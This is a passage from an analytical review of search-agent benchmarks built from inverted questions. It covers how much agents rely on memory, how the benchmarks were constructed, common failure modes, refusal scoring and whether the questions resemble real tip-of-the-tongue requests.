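Smaller models remember far less. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested search systems built on GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and several open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Without search, these systems almost always scored close to zero on BrowseComp-Plus questions. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) likewise reports a closed-book score of 0.00 on BrowseComp-Plus for a model that could guess the answers to 67% of its HotpotQA questions.

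Rousseau and colleagues say the documents in BrowseComp-Plus are too recent for current models to know, but the results from larger models make this unlikely. Small models have probably retained fewer obscure facts than large ones, and part of the gap may come from counting the best of four attempts.

### Searching after the evidence has gone

The second experiment used BrowseComp-Plus because its search tool covers only a fixed collection of documents. For each question, Chen and colleagues labelled an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which support the question's clues, and 2.9 gold documents, which contain the answer, though possibly only implicitly. For example, if a question asks how many publications an author has, the author's own list of seven publications would count as a gold document.

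They also added documents to distract search agents. GPT-4o split each question into about seven smaller queries, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each query. This gave an average of 76 hard negatives per question, pages that look relevant but don't help answer it.

*LiveBrowseComp* removed only the evidence and gold documents from a search index, so six models could search as usual but find nothing that supported the right answer. All six did worse with this index than with no tools, and their average pass@4 was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest drop, from 44.5% without tools to 8.0%, while Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

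The researchers conclude that these agents use search mainly to confirm their own ideas. When they find no confirmation, the agents abandon answers they would have got right from memory.

However, the two conditions also gave the models different instructions. The closed-book prompt told them to commit to a candidate that fits most of the clues and to make their best guess if uncertain. The default search prompt told them to cross-check their sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that thinks of the right answer but withholds it because it finds no supporting evidence has followed the search prompt, but it scores zero.

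The two Kimi models had a different search prompt and still fell by 16.9 and 23.2 points, so the default prompt's wording can't be the whole explanation. But their prompt may also have discouraged guessing.

Removing the evidence still leaves an agent with many hard negatives, pages that match some of the clues and may lead it to a wrong answer. Rousseau and colleagues studied misleading documents more directly by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. They could make these documents irrelevant, or relevant but false.

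When every document was irrelevant, the GPT-5 systems mostly declined to answer or used up their 100 tool calls. Search-R1, an open agent trained with an answer-only reward, usually gave a wrong answer. It did so in 79.2% of runs, compared with 19.5% when the documents were reliable. DR-Tulu, another open agent, gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs with irrelevant documents and 59.1% with relevant but false ones. These figures combine HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus questions.

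Hard negatives are real pages, so they are probably more misleading than unrelated text but less misleading than deliberate falsehoods. Repeating the blocked search with an instruction to guess, and again with only unrelated pages in the index, would show how much each factor contributes.

#### An earlier reversal

Zhou and colleagues saw a similar reversal in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.2% of BrowseComp-ZH questions correctly without web access but only 7.6% with search. They suggest that unreliable pages overrode the model's more accurate knowledge.

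The two scores are not directly comparable, because the 23.2% comes from the model itself and the 7.6% comes from DeepSeek's consumer search product, which searched only once per question. The other two products that searched once also scored low, at 8.0% and 12.2%, while OpenAI's Deep Research, Doubao's deep search and Perplexity searched repeatedly and scored between 22.6% and 42.9%.

The instructions differed here too. Zhou and colleagues told the models without web access, but not the search products, to give a concrete answer from their own knowledge instead of refusing.

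### Where the queries come from

In its third experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each BrowseComp-Plus search query to where it first appeared, either in a retrieved document or in the model's own reasoning. More than half of every model's queries originated in its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% in the later rounds.

This shows that agents rely heavily on their own ideas, but it doesn't show that they guess the final answer. If a question mentions only "a port town", an agent has to think of port towns before it can search for painters who died in them. Those queries would all be model-originated even if the agent had no idea who the painter was.

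*Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) describes a BrowseComp-Plus question that GPT-5.4-mini solved in this way. The agent searched without a specific target. It split the question into 15 smaller queries over five search calls, each call covering a different group of clues, and then checked the documents it had collected. This is one successful run chosen to illustrate a new search tool, so it doesn't show how common the approach is.

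The researchers also checked whether agents used the evidence they found. They counted an evidence document as used if its content appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The four models tested used between 24.7% and 32.2% of the evidence documents they found.

Some of the unused evidence may have been unnecessary, since an agent that has already verified enough clues to identify the answer has little reason to discuss a page about one of the others. But agents also overlook evidence they need. In one of the Korean failures that Lee and colleagues describe, the model reached the relevant book pages but failed to extract and combine the price, category, author and ISBN of a single book.

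*Explore Before Committing* (2026) traces most failures on BrowseComp to early mistakes in exploration. On GAIA and FRAMES, another multi-step test, more failures came from later tool use or from putting the answer together. The paper recommends that an agent with several plausible directions collect and compare evidence before choosing one. Its results fit the idea that agents settle on a guess too soon, although an agent can also go wrong early by starting with an unhelpful clue.

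Forming a hypothesis before searching can be reasonable. An art historian who thought she recognised the painter would also check that name first. The habit does harm when the searcher keeps pursuing a name that the evidence doesn't support, or drops a good one because the first few searches found nothing.

### Questions about the last 90 days

To test agents on facts they were unlikely to know, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the preceding 90 days. They took recent events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. They then removed well-known events, because models can learn about those quickly through later training. A film, for instance, earned points for having few votes and no box-office revenue. The news source shrank from 459,000 articles to about 1,000.

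One of the published questions starts from an eight-minute film released in March 2026. It describes two production companies, one named after a budgeting method from the 1970s in which every cycle starts from zero, and the other with a five-letter name. The film is about diaspora and the search for home, and one artist both directs it and plays the lead. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*

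Three people tried to solve each question, and the team dropped any question that at least one of them solved within 30 minutes. To look for rival answers, four models with search tools each tried every question eight times, and verifiers checked every distinct answer. This search was more thorough than the one for BrowseComp-ZH.

Verifiers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones in the evidence for each question, and discarded the question if they could replace them all. But passing this check doesn't show that a solver needs the recent fact, because the older clues may be enough to identify the answer. In the question about the WorkTime software, for example, the clues about its name, the WHO report and the Canadian developer could probably identify it without the clue about the recent vulnerability.

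This seems to have mattered little in practice. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions, or at most six of the 335.

A separate group of people tried questions from both benchmarks and spent at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. The researchers take this as evidence that the answers in the two sets are equally hard to find by searching.

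### How much of the drop comes from memory

Search agents did much worse on the new questions. The table shows scores averaged over four attempts, except in the last column, which shows pass@4 scores from the closed-book condition of the blocked-search experiment.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points | Closed-book pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 | – |
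| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 | 23.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 | 44.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 | 25.5% |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 | 21.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 | 22.5% |
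| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 | – |

The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the scores in the paper show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of 28.6.

If memory helped only by supplying complete answers, removing that help should lower a model's score by at most about its closed-book score. Five of the six models with both figures lost more. For example, GLM 5.1 dropped by 34.1 points, although it had answered only 23.3% of the questions from memory, even with four attempts. MiniMax, which had answered far more questions from memory than the others, dropped slightly less than GLM 5.1.

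Partial knowledge could explain some of the remaining drop. A model that can't name the painter may still be able to name the café an exhibiting group used, and so need fewer searches. A closed-book test doesn't measure this because it counts only complete answers.

The new questions may also make searching harder for reasons unrelated to memory. A short film with almost no audience may have only two or three pages about it, and a search engine may not have indexed them all. The agents used a single search service, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The agents also had no context management, which would have hurt them more on the new questions if those needed longer searches.

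The human results count against the idea that the new questions are simply harder, since people also had to find these pages. But a small study could miss a real difference. The models lost about 44% of their average score, and the same proportional loss would have lowered people's score from 30% to about 17%. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take well over 100 attempts on each benchmark. People may also be better than the models at using a film or vulnerability database once they find it.

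The distribution of search lengths is better evidence that agents rely partly on memory. On BrowseComp, agents solved a noticeable group of questions in very few turns, as they would if they already suspected the answer. This group largely disappeared on the new questions, although the 30-minute human check would also have removed some questions that can be solved quickly.

#### Whether the rankings really changed

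The researchers also argue that BrowseComp scores are a poor guide to how well a model searches for recent facts. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.53 between the two benchmarks, compared with 0.79 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in an exact straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Recalculating from the published scores gives 0.58 for the first correlation and confirms the second. But the first is low largely because of DeepSeek v3.2, which had the lowest BrowseComp score but a fairly good score on the new questions. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.81. For the same ten models, the correlation between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH is 0.74, which reverses the difference the researchers emphasise.

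There is also some doubt about DeepSeek v3.2's BrowseComp score, because its 51.4 on BrowseComp and 65.0 on BrowseComp-ZH are identical to the scores Wang and colleagues took from developers' published reports. If the LiveBrowseComp researchers used those figures too, DeepSeek v3.2's small drop may come from comparing two different search set-ups. Absolute scores fall sharply for nearly every other model, but the evidence for a change in ranking is weak.

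### Other ways to keep memory out

Wang and colleagues found a similar drop with questions generated by an automatic pipeline. Each of the 400 English and 400 Chinese questions in EvoBrowseComp has an answer based on information that became available after 1 January 2026. The pipeline also allows older facts as clues if a language model doesn't rate them as too widely known.

| Model | BrowseComp | EvoBrowseComp, English | Drop in points |
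|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 23.0% | 28.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 69.0% | 42.0% | 27.0 |
| GLM-5 | 62.0% | 39.2% | 22.8 |

DeepSeek v3.2 has the largest drop of the three on this benchmark, which is another reason not to conclude much from its small drop on the other.

The comparison is imperfect because the BrowseComp scores come from developers' reports, while Wang and colleagues limited agents to 40 tool calls on the new questions. The limit made a big difference for some models. With maximum reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded it on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower reasoning setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%.

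Faulty questions probably lowered the scores as well. When people examined 400 of the questions, 87.8% passed every check for accurate evidence, clear wording and an answer that followed from the evidence.

Without tools, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 9.0% of the English questions and 14.0% of the Chinese ones. The paper's introduction says that scores without tools are below 11%, which is true only of the English set. Opus 4.8 may have learned some facts from 2026 in training, or it may have guessed the answers from the older clues.

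Recent questions also become answerable from memory as developers train models on newer data. Wang and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every year by removing questions that most of the best models can answer without tools and generating new ones. More frequent updates would be expensive, since the first version took about 40,000 GPU hours, and there may not be enough new facts for them.

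*HyperBrowseComp* (2026) has 423 hand-written questions that cover 13 languages and include evidence in images, audio, video and maps. Several models tried to answer them without internet access, to check that memory alone wouldn't be enough. The best agent then scored 31.68% with search, but the languages and media may explain the low score as much as the check on memory does.

A check like this works for old facts as well as new ones, so question writers don't have to rely on recent events that few pages describe. However, it can only detect answers that the tested models have already learned. A later model may have learned more of them, so researchers would have to repeat the check before treating that model's score as a measure of searching.

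## Whether filtering by constraints amounts to research

An agent that can't recall the answer has to search for it, but that search may still be much narrower than research. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) criticizes BrowseComp and WebShaper on these grounds. The clues in an inverted question together identify the answer, so the solver only has to find whatever matches them. A researcher without such clues has to discover which facts bear on the problem, form ideas about how those facts might lead to an answer, and decide where to look next.

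The researchers call a list of identifying attributes "specification hinting." They argue it turns research into constraint satisfaction, where the solver checks candidates against conditions someone else chose.

### Three versions of one question

They illustrate the charge with three questions about Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer. The answer to each is Graham Cornes.

| Version | Question | The solver's task |
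|---|---|---|
| Path given | Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes? | Follow the links in order |
| Attributes given | Which former footballer presents on radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | Find the person who fits |
| No hints | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? | Find a route to the answer |

On the open web, the third question is the easiest, because a search for the son will probably return the father's name. The researchers made it hard by removing the direct link between the two men from the agent's copy of Wikipedia. They then found the shortest chain of links that still connected the men, and masked each person in it until the agent had visited the preceding page in the chain. The agent has to go from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, then to her husband Graham, and work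 out that Graham is Kane's father.

That last step is likely but not certain, since half-brothers can have different fathers. The question still tests a skill that genealogists use when they can't find a birth record and have to reason from the records of relatives. But its difficulty comes entirely from the masking, not from a lack of hints.

### What the masked Wikipedia test found

The WebDetective benchmark has 200 questions without hints. A draft question passed screening only if the language model Qwen3-235B failed to answer it from memory, answered it correctly when given all the evidence in the chain, and failed again whenever one piece was missing. Two annotators reviewed about 450 drafts that passed and kept 200, of which 55% need two steps and 31% need three.

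The researchers tested 25 models, with a limit of 40 tool calls per question and 32,000 tokens of context. They counted a model as having enough evidence if it had visited every page in the chain, could supply the missing facts when asked directly, or had visited other pages that were enough to answer the question.

| Model | Correct | Had enough evidence | Refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 71.0% | 9.37% |
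| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.89% |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 74.0% | 37.63% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5% | 74.0% | 28.57% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 18.5% | 53.5% | 0.00% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 13.5% | 54.5% | 53.95% |

These are all 2025 models, so even the best score, 56.0%, is a poor guide to what current agents can do. With 200 questions, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about seven points.

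Refusal F1 combines two rates: the share of a model's refusals that were justified, and the share of questions it refused among those it lacked the evidence to answer. The published percentages imply that GPT-5 lacked enough evidence on 42 questions but refused only two of them. It also refused one question that it had enough evidence to answer.

However, the measure counts any answer given without enough evidence as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is right. By the same calculation, GPT-5 answered 13 of those 42 questions correctly, and o3-Pro answered 29 of its 58 correctly. A model that recalls an answer, or infers it from partial evidence, is not necessarily wrong to give it. GPT-5's 27 wrong answers without enough evidence are more concerning.

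#### Why the test doesn't settle the charge

The researchers conclude that current systems are good at following a given path but fail when they have to discover one. They didn't give the models the same questions with and without hints, so the low scores could come from the missing hints, the masked pages, the limits on context and tool calls, or some combination. Asking all three versions of the Kane Cornes question on the same masked pages would isolate the effect of the hints.

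By the same calculation, GPT-5 also had enough evidence before it failed in 70 of its 99 failures. The charge could explain some of these, because an agent may open the right pages without noticing which connections matter. But an agent may also lose track of the evidence in a long record of searches, and hints about the answer wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

In one failure, an agent learned that Chad was Kane's brother, didn't open Chad's page, and concluded that the answer wasn't available. It gave up too soon, but the masking had made its conclusion more reasonable. When a footballer's biography on the real Wikipedia doesn't mention a famous father, that is some evidence that the site doesn't record one, and an agent can't tell a masked fact from one that nobody wrote down.

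### Why solvers can't simply go through a list

The main argument for counting filtering as research is that matching constraints on the open web takes more judgement than it sounds. *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes BrowseComp questions as requiring an agent to reword its queries repeatedly, combine evidence from different pages and eliminate candidates that fit only some of the clues.

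In the version of the painter example with four vague clues, even the most restrictive clue, that he died in a port town, fits about 1,000 of the 10,000 painters. No website is likely to list them, and opening 1,000 biographies isn't practical, so the solver has to choose the clue most likely to lead to a short list, perhaps by guessing which short-lived group the question means. If that fails, the solver has to try another group or clue.

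Lee and colleagues say that their question writers typically chose attributes with a large search space. GPT-5.5 had only ten search calls for each Korean question, so it can't have found its correct answers by checking thousands of candidates one by one. It may have guessed some of them from memory. When memory is little help, as with the recent questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, agents' searches become longer and more exploratory.

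The reply is weaker for questions that contain an overly selective clue of the kind Deng and colleagues warn about. Such a question may be little more than a lookup, no matter how many other clues it has.

#### How much later searches depend on earlier ones

If solving an inverted question only meant checking separate conditions, an agent could write all its queries at the start. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how much agents' queries depended on one another. They turned each trajectory into a graph and connected two queries if the agent had used the results of the first to write the second, or had written the second because the first failed. They measured the longest chains of connected queries.

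On BrowseComp, the open agent MiroThinker and Tongyi DeepResearch did more than run a series of independent checks. Across 150 questions, MiroThinker had a median chain length of 26 and made a median of 103 queries. Tongyi DeepResearch had a median chain length of 16 and made a median of 67 queries. On the parallel questions of WebWalker-Hard, no agent had a median chain length above three.

But the graphs record what agents did, which may differ from what the questions required. When Sang and colleagues ran GPT-5 in the Tongyi software, its median chain on BrowseComp was only three queries long, so some of the longer chains may have come from inefficient searching.

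#### How far a fixed routine can get

*Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) automated the start of the search. Its program has the agent's model split the question into clues and searches for each one separately. It uses the results to reword each clue in the documents' own terms, then searches again with the clue, the new wording and the full question. It merges the results and ranks them by relevance to the whole question. The agent starts with the highest-ranked documents and then searches as usual.

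Adding a program that searches for every clue, without deciding which is most promising, raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 83.1% to 90.5%, removing about 44% of its errors. This supports the charge that filtering by constraints isn't research, since a mechanical routine did part of the work better than the agent's own judgement. But the agent still had to search further to fill the gaps.

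The retrieval system in *From Crawled to Published* splits each question into smaller queries, runs them all in parallel and gives the retrieved passages to GPT-5-mini. It does no further searches, so no query can use a name that another one has found. The system answered 79% of 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, although the model had answered none of them from memory. Most of these questions could therefore be answered by finding passages about the separate clues and matching them.

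The system searched a collection that contained only the documents for those 100 questions, without the usual hard negatives. When GPT-5-mini tried the same questions with live web search, it scored about 38%. The size of the web probably explains much of the difference, although the search tools also differed and the small collection was certain to contain the evidence.

These results don't rule out either view. An agent on the open web has to choose clues, reword queries and backtrack, which are skills researchers need. But these skills seem necessary mainly because the web is so large. When the relevant documents are easy to retrieve, most of the questions are essentially matching tasks.

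### Where agents go wrong

If filtering were trivial, agents would rarely fail at it once they had found relevant pages. Lee and colleagues identified nine kinds of failure in failed attempts at their hand-written Korean questions, then targeted eight of them with their machine-written questions. The last column shows how many of the 100 machine-written questions caused each kind of failure, and a question can count towards more than one.

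| Failure | What happens | Machine-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Poor start | The first searches take a useless direction | 1 |
| Page access | The agent can't reach evidence behind a difficult page structure | 14 |
| Broken connection | The agent fails to link evidence from loosely related sources | 13 |
| Misread data | The agent misreads a table, list or database page | 59 |
| Wrong selection | The agent finds relevant evidence but picks the wrong source or candidate | 6 |
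| Unresolved name | The agent misses a rare name, alias or spelling variant | 8 |
| Lost constraint | The agent's candidate meets only some of the constraints | 21 |
| Faulty reasoning | The agent makes a mistake in counting, ordering, comparison or date arithmetic | 13 |
| Unfinished run | The agent stops early or gives no valid answer | Not targeted |

The counts partly reflect which failures were easiest for the question-writing agent to cause, so we can't infer from them how common each failure is elsewhere. For the hand-written questions, Lee and colleagues say that most failures after an agent has retrieved the evidence are broken connections, wrong selections, lost constraints or unfinished runs.

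They describe three patterns in which such errors build up over a search:

- **Settling on a candidate too early.** One question required the agent to identify a television drama before searching its soundtrack. A model started from the song clues instead, settled on the drama *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo* and returned a song from it. It was the wrong drama.
- **Never combining the clues.** Another question asked for a K-pop group and gave clues about a competition before its debut, a member's nationality and its albums. The answer was Ladies' Code. A model searched for each clue, matched them to different artists and answered with Winner, a group that didn't fit the album clue.
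- **Attaching a fact to the wrong thing.** A third question led from a drama to an actress's award year, then to a political attack, the region where it happened, a university there and the words of its school song. The model never identified the region, and it returned a line from the wrong institution's song.

More searching didn't reliably prevent these errors. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2 search calls on the Korean questions it got wrong and 7.1 on those it got right, though harder questions take more searching. On a sample of 100 questions, raising the limit from 10 calls to 20 lowered one model's score by 1 point and raised another's by 4, but both changes are small enough to be chance.

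The K-pop example is a failure of filtering, because the model didn't apply all the conditions to the same group. Filtering can therefore be hard for an agent without amounting to research. Settling on the wrong drama is more like a common research mistake, in which an investigator adopts a theory early and looks only for supporting evidence. A well-written inverted question can expose this habit, because the wrong candidate will fail at least one clue.

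Better record-keeping may help with both kinds of question. The WebDetective researchers built an agent that stores each piece of evidence under an identifier and checks every claim in a proposed answer against its source. With this design, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 20.0% to 25.0%, and a newer version's rose from 20.5% to 28.5%. The agent also ran three searches in parallel for up to three rounds, so some of the gain may have come from searching more.

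#### Wrong answers that fit some of the clues

The live web-search agent in *From Crawled to Published* failed on 63 of the 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions. In 33 cases, it found nothing that fitted every clue, and it gave no answer. In the other 30, it named something that fitted only some of the clues. For example, one question asked for an artist's birth name. The correct answer was Emmanuel Kwesi Danso Arthur Junior, but the agent named a different artist, Amaarae.

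All 30 wrong answers cited at least one source. A user who opened one might well find support for one of the clues and assume the agent had checked the rest.

The 33 non-answers are more encouraging, because they came despite instructions to commit to a single answer. GPT-5 had declined only three of the 200 questions on WebDetective. Inverted questions may help an agent notice that it has failed, because they supply many conditions to check a candidate against. "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" gives an agent far fewer ways to rule out a wrong name. But the two experiments used different models and instructions, so this is only a possible explanation.

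Even with many conditions to check, GPT-5.5 often gave a wrong answer instead of none. Of the 60 Korean questions that people also tried, it answered 26 correctly and 24 incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other 10. People gave only 7 wrong answers, but they also gave only 9 correct ones and ran out of time on the other 44.

Sang and colleagues found a more general link between unchecked clues and wrong answers. They scored each trajectory on how well the searches behind its answer covered the question's constraints, whether the evidence had the expected structure, and how much the answer relied on memory. The combined score separated correct from incorrect trajectories with ROC AUCs of 0.84 to 0.86, but these figures don't show how much checking the constraints contributed alone. Some wrong answers had high scores because the agent had built a coherent case for the wrong target.

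### How the promise of one answer helps the solver

The solver of an inverted question knows that exactly one answer exists, which a researcher usually doesn't know. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes the BrowseComp-ZH questions as written backwards from a short answer to ensure that the answer is unique. But writing backwards ensures only that at least one answer exists, so careful question writers also look for other answers that fit the constraints.

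The promise makes partial matches much more informative. Suppose someone working on the exact version of the painter question finds a man who was born in 1863 and taught at the academy. About two other painters would match both clues by chance. If exactly one painter fits all four clues, this man has about a 43% chance of being the answer, so he is well worth investigating.

Now suppose someone compiled the four clues from unreliable notes, so they may not describe any real painter. If the clues are independent, the chance that this man also exhibited with the group and died in the town is 1 in 40 times 1 in 200, or 1 in 8,000. The evidence about him is the same in both cases, so he is such a strong candidate in the puzzle only because an answer is guaranteed to exist.

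The promise that exactly one painter fits also lets a solver going through the 250 exhibitors stop at the first match, about halfway through on average. Without that promise, the solver would have to check all 250 to know whether a second painter fits. If the promise holds and the first 249 don't fit, the last one must be the answer, even before the solver opens his biography.

The solver can also assume that every clue is true and that public pages contain the evidence. The solver can therefore rule out a candidate that fails one clue, unless the clue is vague or a source is wrong. A researcher more often has to consider that the description itself may be wrong.

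### What the format leaves out

An inverted question can't test whether an agent chooses a good question, because the author has already chosen it. A historian studying the exhibiting group would have to decide whether one member's death matters, or whether the group's finances would explain more. A grader can't check that decision against an answer key, as they could a name.

The format also mostly avoids conflicts between sources. Lee and colleagues returned questions to their writers if the evidence was inconsistent. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes cases in which an agent must decide which source to trust.

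In *From Crawled to Published*, the web-search agent failed on 38 of 50 single-fact questions about company accounts, usually because it had found the right company but the wrong figure. For one company, the answer key listed a loss per share of $0.12, taken from an official filing, while the figure on the web was $30.92. The researchers attribute such differences to changes in the number of shares. Other conflicts came from restated accounts or different definitions of the same measure.

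Questions on which sources conflict can also have short answers, so a test with an answer key can include them. But whoever writes the key has to treat one source as authoritative. If the question names that source, the agent no longer has to decide which one to trust. Otherwise, the agent may be marked wrong for a defensible choice.

Inverted questions also leave out cases where no answer exists. Each one is built from a known answer, so an agent is always right to keep looking. MultiHop-RAG, a test that Hamidi Rad and colleagues also used, includes questions that its 609 news articles can't answer, and a system passes them by declining to answer. A team could adapt inverted questions by changing one clue so that nothing in a fixed collection fits, but on the open web nobody could be sure that the altered question had no answer.

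All 200 of WebDetective's questions have answers, so it doesn't test whether an agent can recognise that there is nothing to find. Its refusal score instead measures whether an agent notices that its own search is incomplete.

Finally, an inverted question doesn't require a written synthesis. An agent may have to combine evidence from a dozen pages, but the grader checks only a name or a date, so the agent doesn't have to explain how strong the evidence is, describe a disagreement or decide what to leave out. *Explore Before Committing* says that answer quality on ResearchRubrics, which grades long research tasks against a list of criteria, depends on more than locating a single entity. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model whose developers also tested it on BrowseComp, attributes the model's weaker performance on ResearchRubrics to shallow searching and a tendency to rely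 on memory.

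## How far the questions resemble what people ask

Doubts about whether test queries resemble real ones are much older than search agents. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) trace them to the Cranfield experiments, an early series of document retrieval tests. Inverted questions give more reason for doubt than most test queries, because whoever writes one already has the answer.

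A question can resemble a real request in its wording, in the asker's situation (what they know, what they lack and what led them to search), or in the form of the answer (such as a name, a list, an explanation or a recommendation).

A question can be realistic in one of these respects but not another. A language model could easily rewrite the vague version of the painter question as a chatty forum post, which would make the wording look real. The situation would still be odd, because hardly anyone would know that a painter died in a port town and exhibited with a short-lived group but not know his name. The type of answer would be realistic, since people often ask for a single name.

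### Questions that arise while browsing

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GISA* mainly that questions written backwards from an answer often differ from what people need to know. They also raise two possibilities, which they don't present as findings. Some of these questions may be impossible to solve by searching forwards from the clues, and tuning agents to them may not make the agents more useful. In tests for *LiveBrowseComp*, people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, so a fair number can be solved forwards.

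For their own benchmark, Zhu and colleagues recruited 15 graduate students who specialise in information retrieval. The students browsed websites on BrowseComp's ten topics and wrote down questions that occurred to them. In the published example, someone reading about the South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol and martial law wonders what martial law is and whether the country has had it before.

The students then turned each note into a formal query with a structured answer. The martial law question became a request for a table of every South Korean president and whether each had declared martial law. The students checked that no web page already gave the complete answer, and the team dropped any query that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered perfectly from memory. That left 373 queries. The answers to 150 of them change over time, and the team plans to update those answers every month.

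The process starts naturally, since the students thought of the questions without knowing the answers. But someone who wonders whether martial law has precedents would probably be happy with a sentence or two. Formal queries that ask for a table also have to specify its columns and how to sort it, so they average 98 tokens, compared with 43 for those that ask for a single item.

The best agent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet with reasoning mode on, scored 19.30% under exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is identical to the answer key. The counts of correct answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

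| Answer type | Queries | Exactly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item | 22 | 14 | 63.6% |
| Unordered set | 50 | 14 | 28.0% |
| Ordered list | 48 | 11 | 22.9% |
| Table | 253 | 33 | 13.0% |
| All | 373 | 72 | 19.3% |

The answer to 68% of the queries is a table, with 46 values on average. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each value right, independently of the others, would complete a 46-value table without an error only 9% of the time. If the four answer types had been equally common, the same results on each type would have averaged 32%.

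Formatting errors lower the score further. Zhu and colleagues examined 50 of Claude's failures and classed 31.7% of the errors they found as failures to follow instructions, such as a wrong column header, which a person reading the table would barely notice. On queries that ask for sets, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research returned about the same mix of right and wrong items as Claude but got only half as many sets exactly right.

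The 19.30% mostly reflects how hard it is to fill in a long table perfectly, so it doesn't show that realistic questions are harder than inverted ones. The 22 single-item queries are the closest in form to BrowseComp's, but a result of 14 out of 22 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 80%.

The queries came from people recruited to think of questions on topics chosen in advance, so they aren't a sample of what people ask search agents. They are still closer to what a curious person would ask than inverted questions are. The share of queries answered with a table isn't based on how often people want one.

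### Half-remembered films, books and people

The best argument that inverted questions are realistic is that people ask similar ones when they have forgotten a name. For example, someone may remember fragments of a film they saw years ago and want its title. Researchers call this kind of search tip-of-the-tongue retrieval. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Brown and McNeill, who described this state as partial access to a memory. People could often give the first letter of a missing word or its number of syllables. Similarly, people who forget a film's title may remember minor details but not the one that would identify it.

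A request for help identifying something half-remembered, such as a film, resembles an inverted question. It gives several indirect clues to one thing that exists, and the answer is usually a name. It is hard to answer but easy to check, because the asker will probably recognise the right film on seeing it. Many people post these requests on dedicated websites after search engines have failed them, so those posts, like BrowseComp's questions, have already been screened for difficulty.

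#### What people remember

But real requests contain a different kind of detail. In *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval*, Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) studied posts on the website I Remember This Movie. Two of the researchers labelled all 8,030 sentences in 1,000 posts. The table shows some of the labels, and a sentence could have several.

| What the sentence contains | Share of sentences |
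|---|---|
| A scene | 36.5% |
| An expression of uncertainty | 35.4% |
| An object in a scene | 26.7% |
| A greeting, thanks or similar | 10.8% |
| When the asker saw the film | 8.6% |
| When the film came out | 5.4% |
| A comparison, such as "looks like Brad Pitt" | 3.0% |
| A real person connected with the film | 1.2% |

The share for uncertainty is rougher than it looks, because the two researchers agreed only moderately on which sentences expressed it.

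Inverted questions rely heavily on recorded facts, such as birth years, awards and the number of episodes in a series. People who have forgotten a film's title mostly describe scenes they saw. A plot summary may mention such a scene, but there is no list of films sorted by scene, so an agent can't narrow down the candidates as it could with the 250 exhibitors.

About 10% of the sentences describe the circumstances in which the asker watched the film. One person was so young that their parents turned it off, which suggests it wasn't a children's film. Another watched it around the same time as *Hard Candy*, which points to a release around 2005. These details are almost useless as search terms, but an agent that draws the right inference can use them to rule films out. Some people also list searches that have already failed, such as looking through the films of an actor they had in mind.

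Memories can also be wrong. Hagen and colleagues analyzed 2,755 questions on Yahoo! Answers and found that 240 (8.7%) contained a false memory, such as the wrong actor, according to Arguello and colleagues. Most of the people asking were looking for a website, so the rate for films may be different.

The posts on the film site probably understate how confused real requests can be. Arguello and colleagues kept only posts where the poster had confirmed an answer, because they couldn't be sure the others described real films. A post with a serious mistake is less likely to get an answer, and so less likely to be in the sample.

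#### What one false clue does

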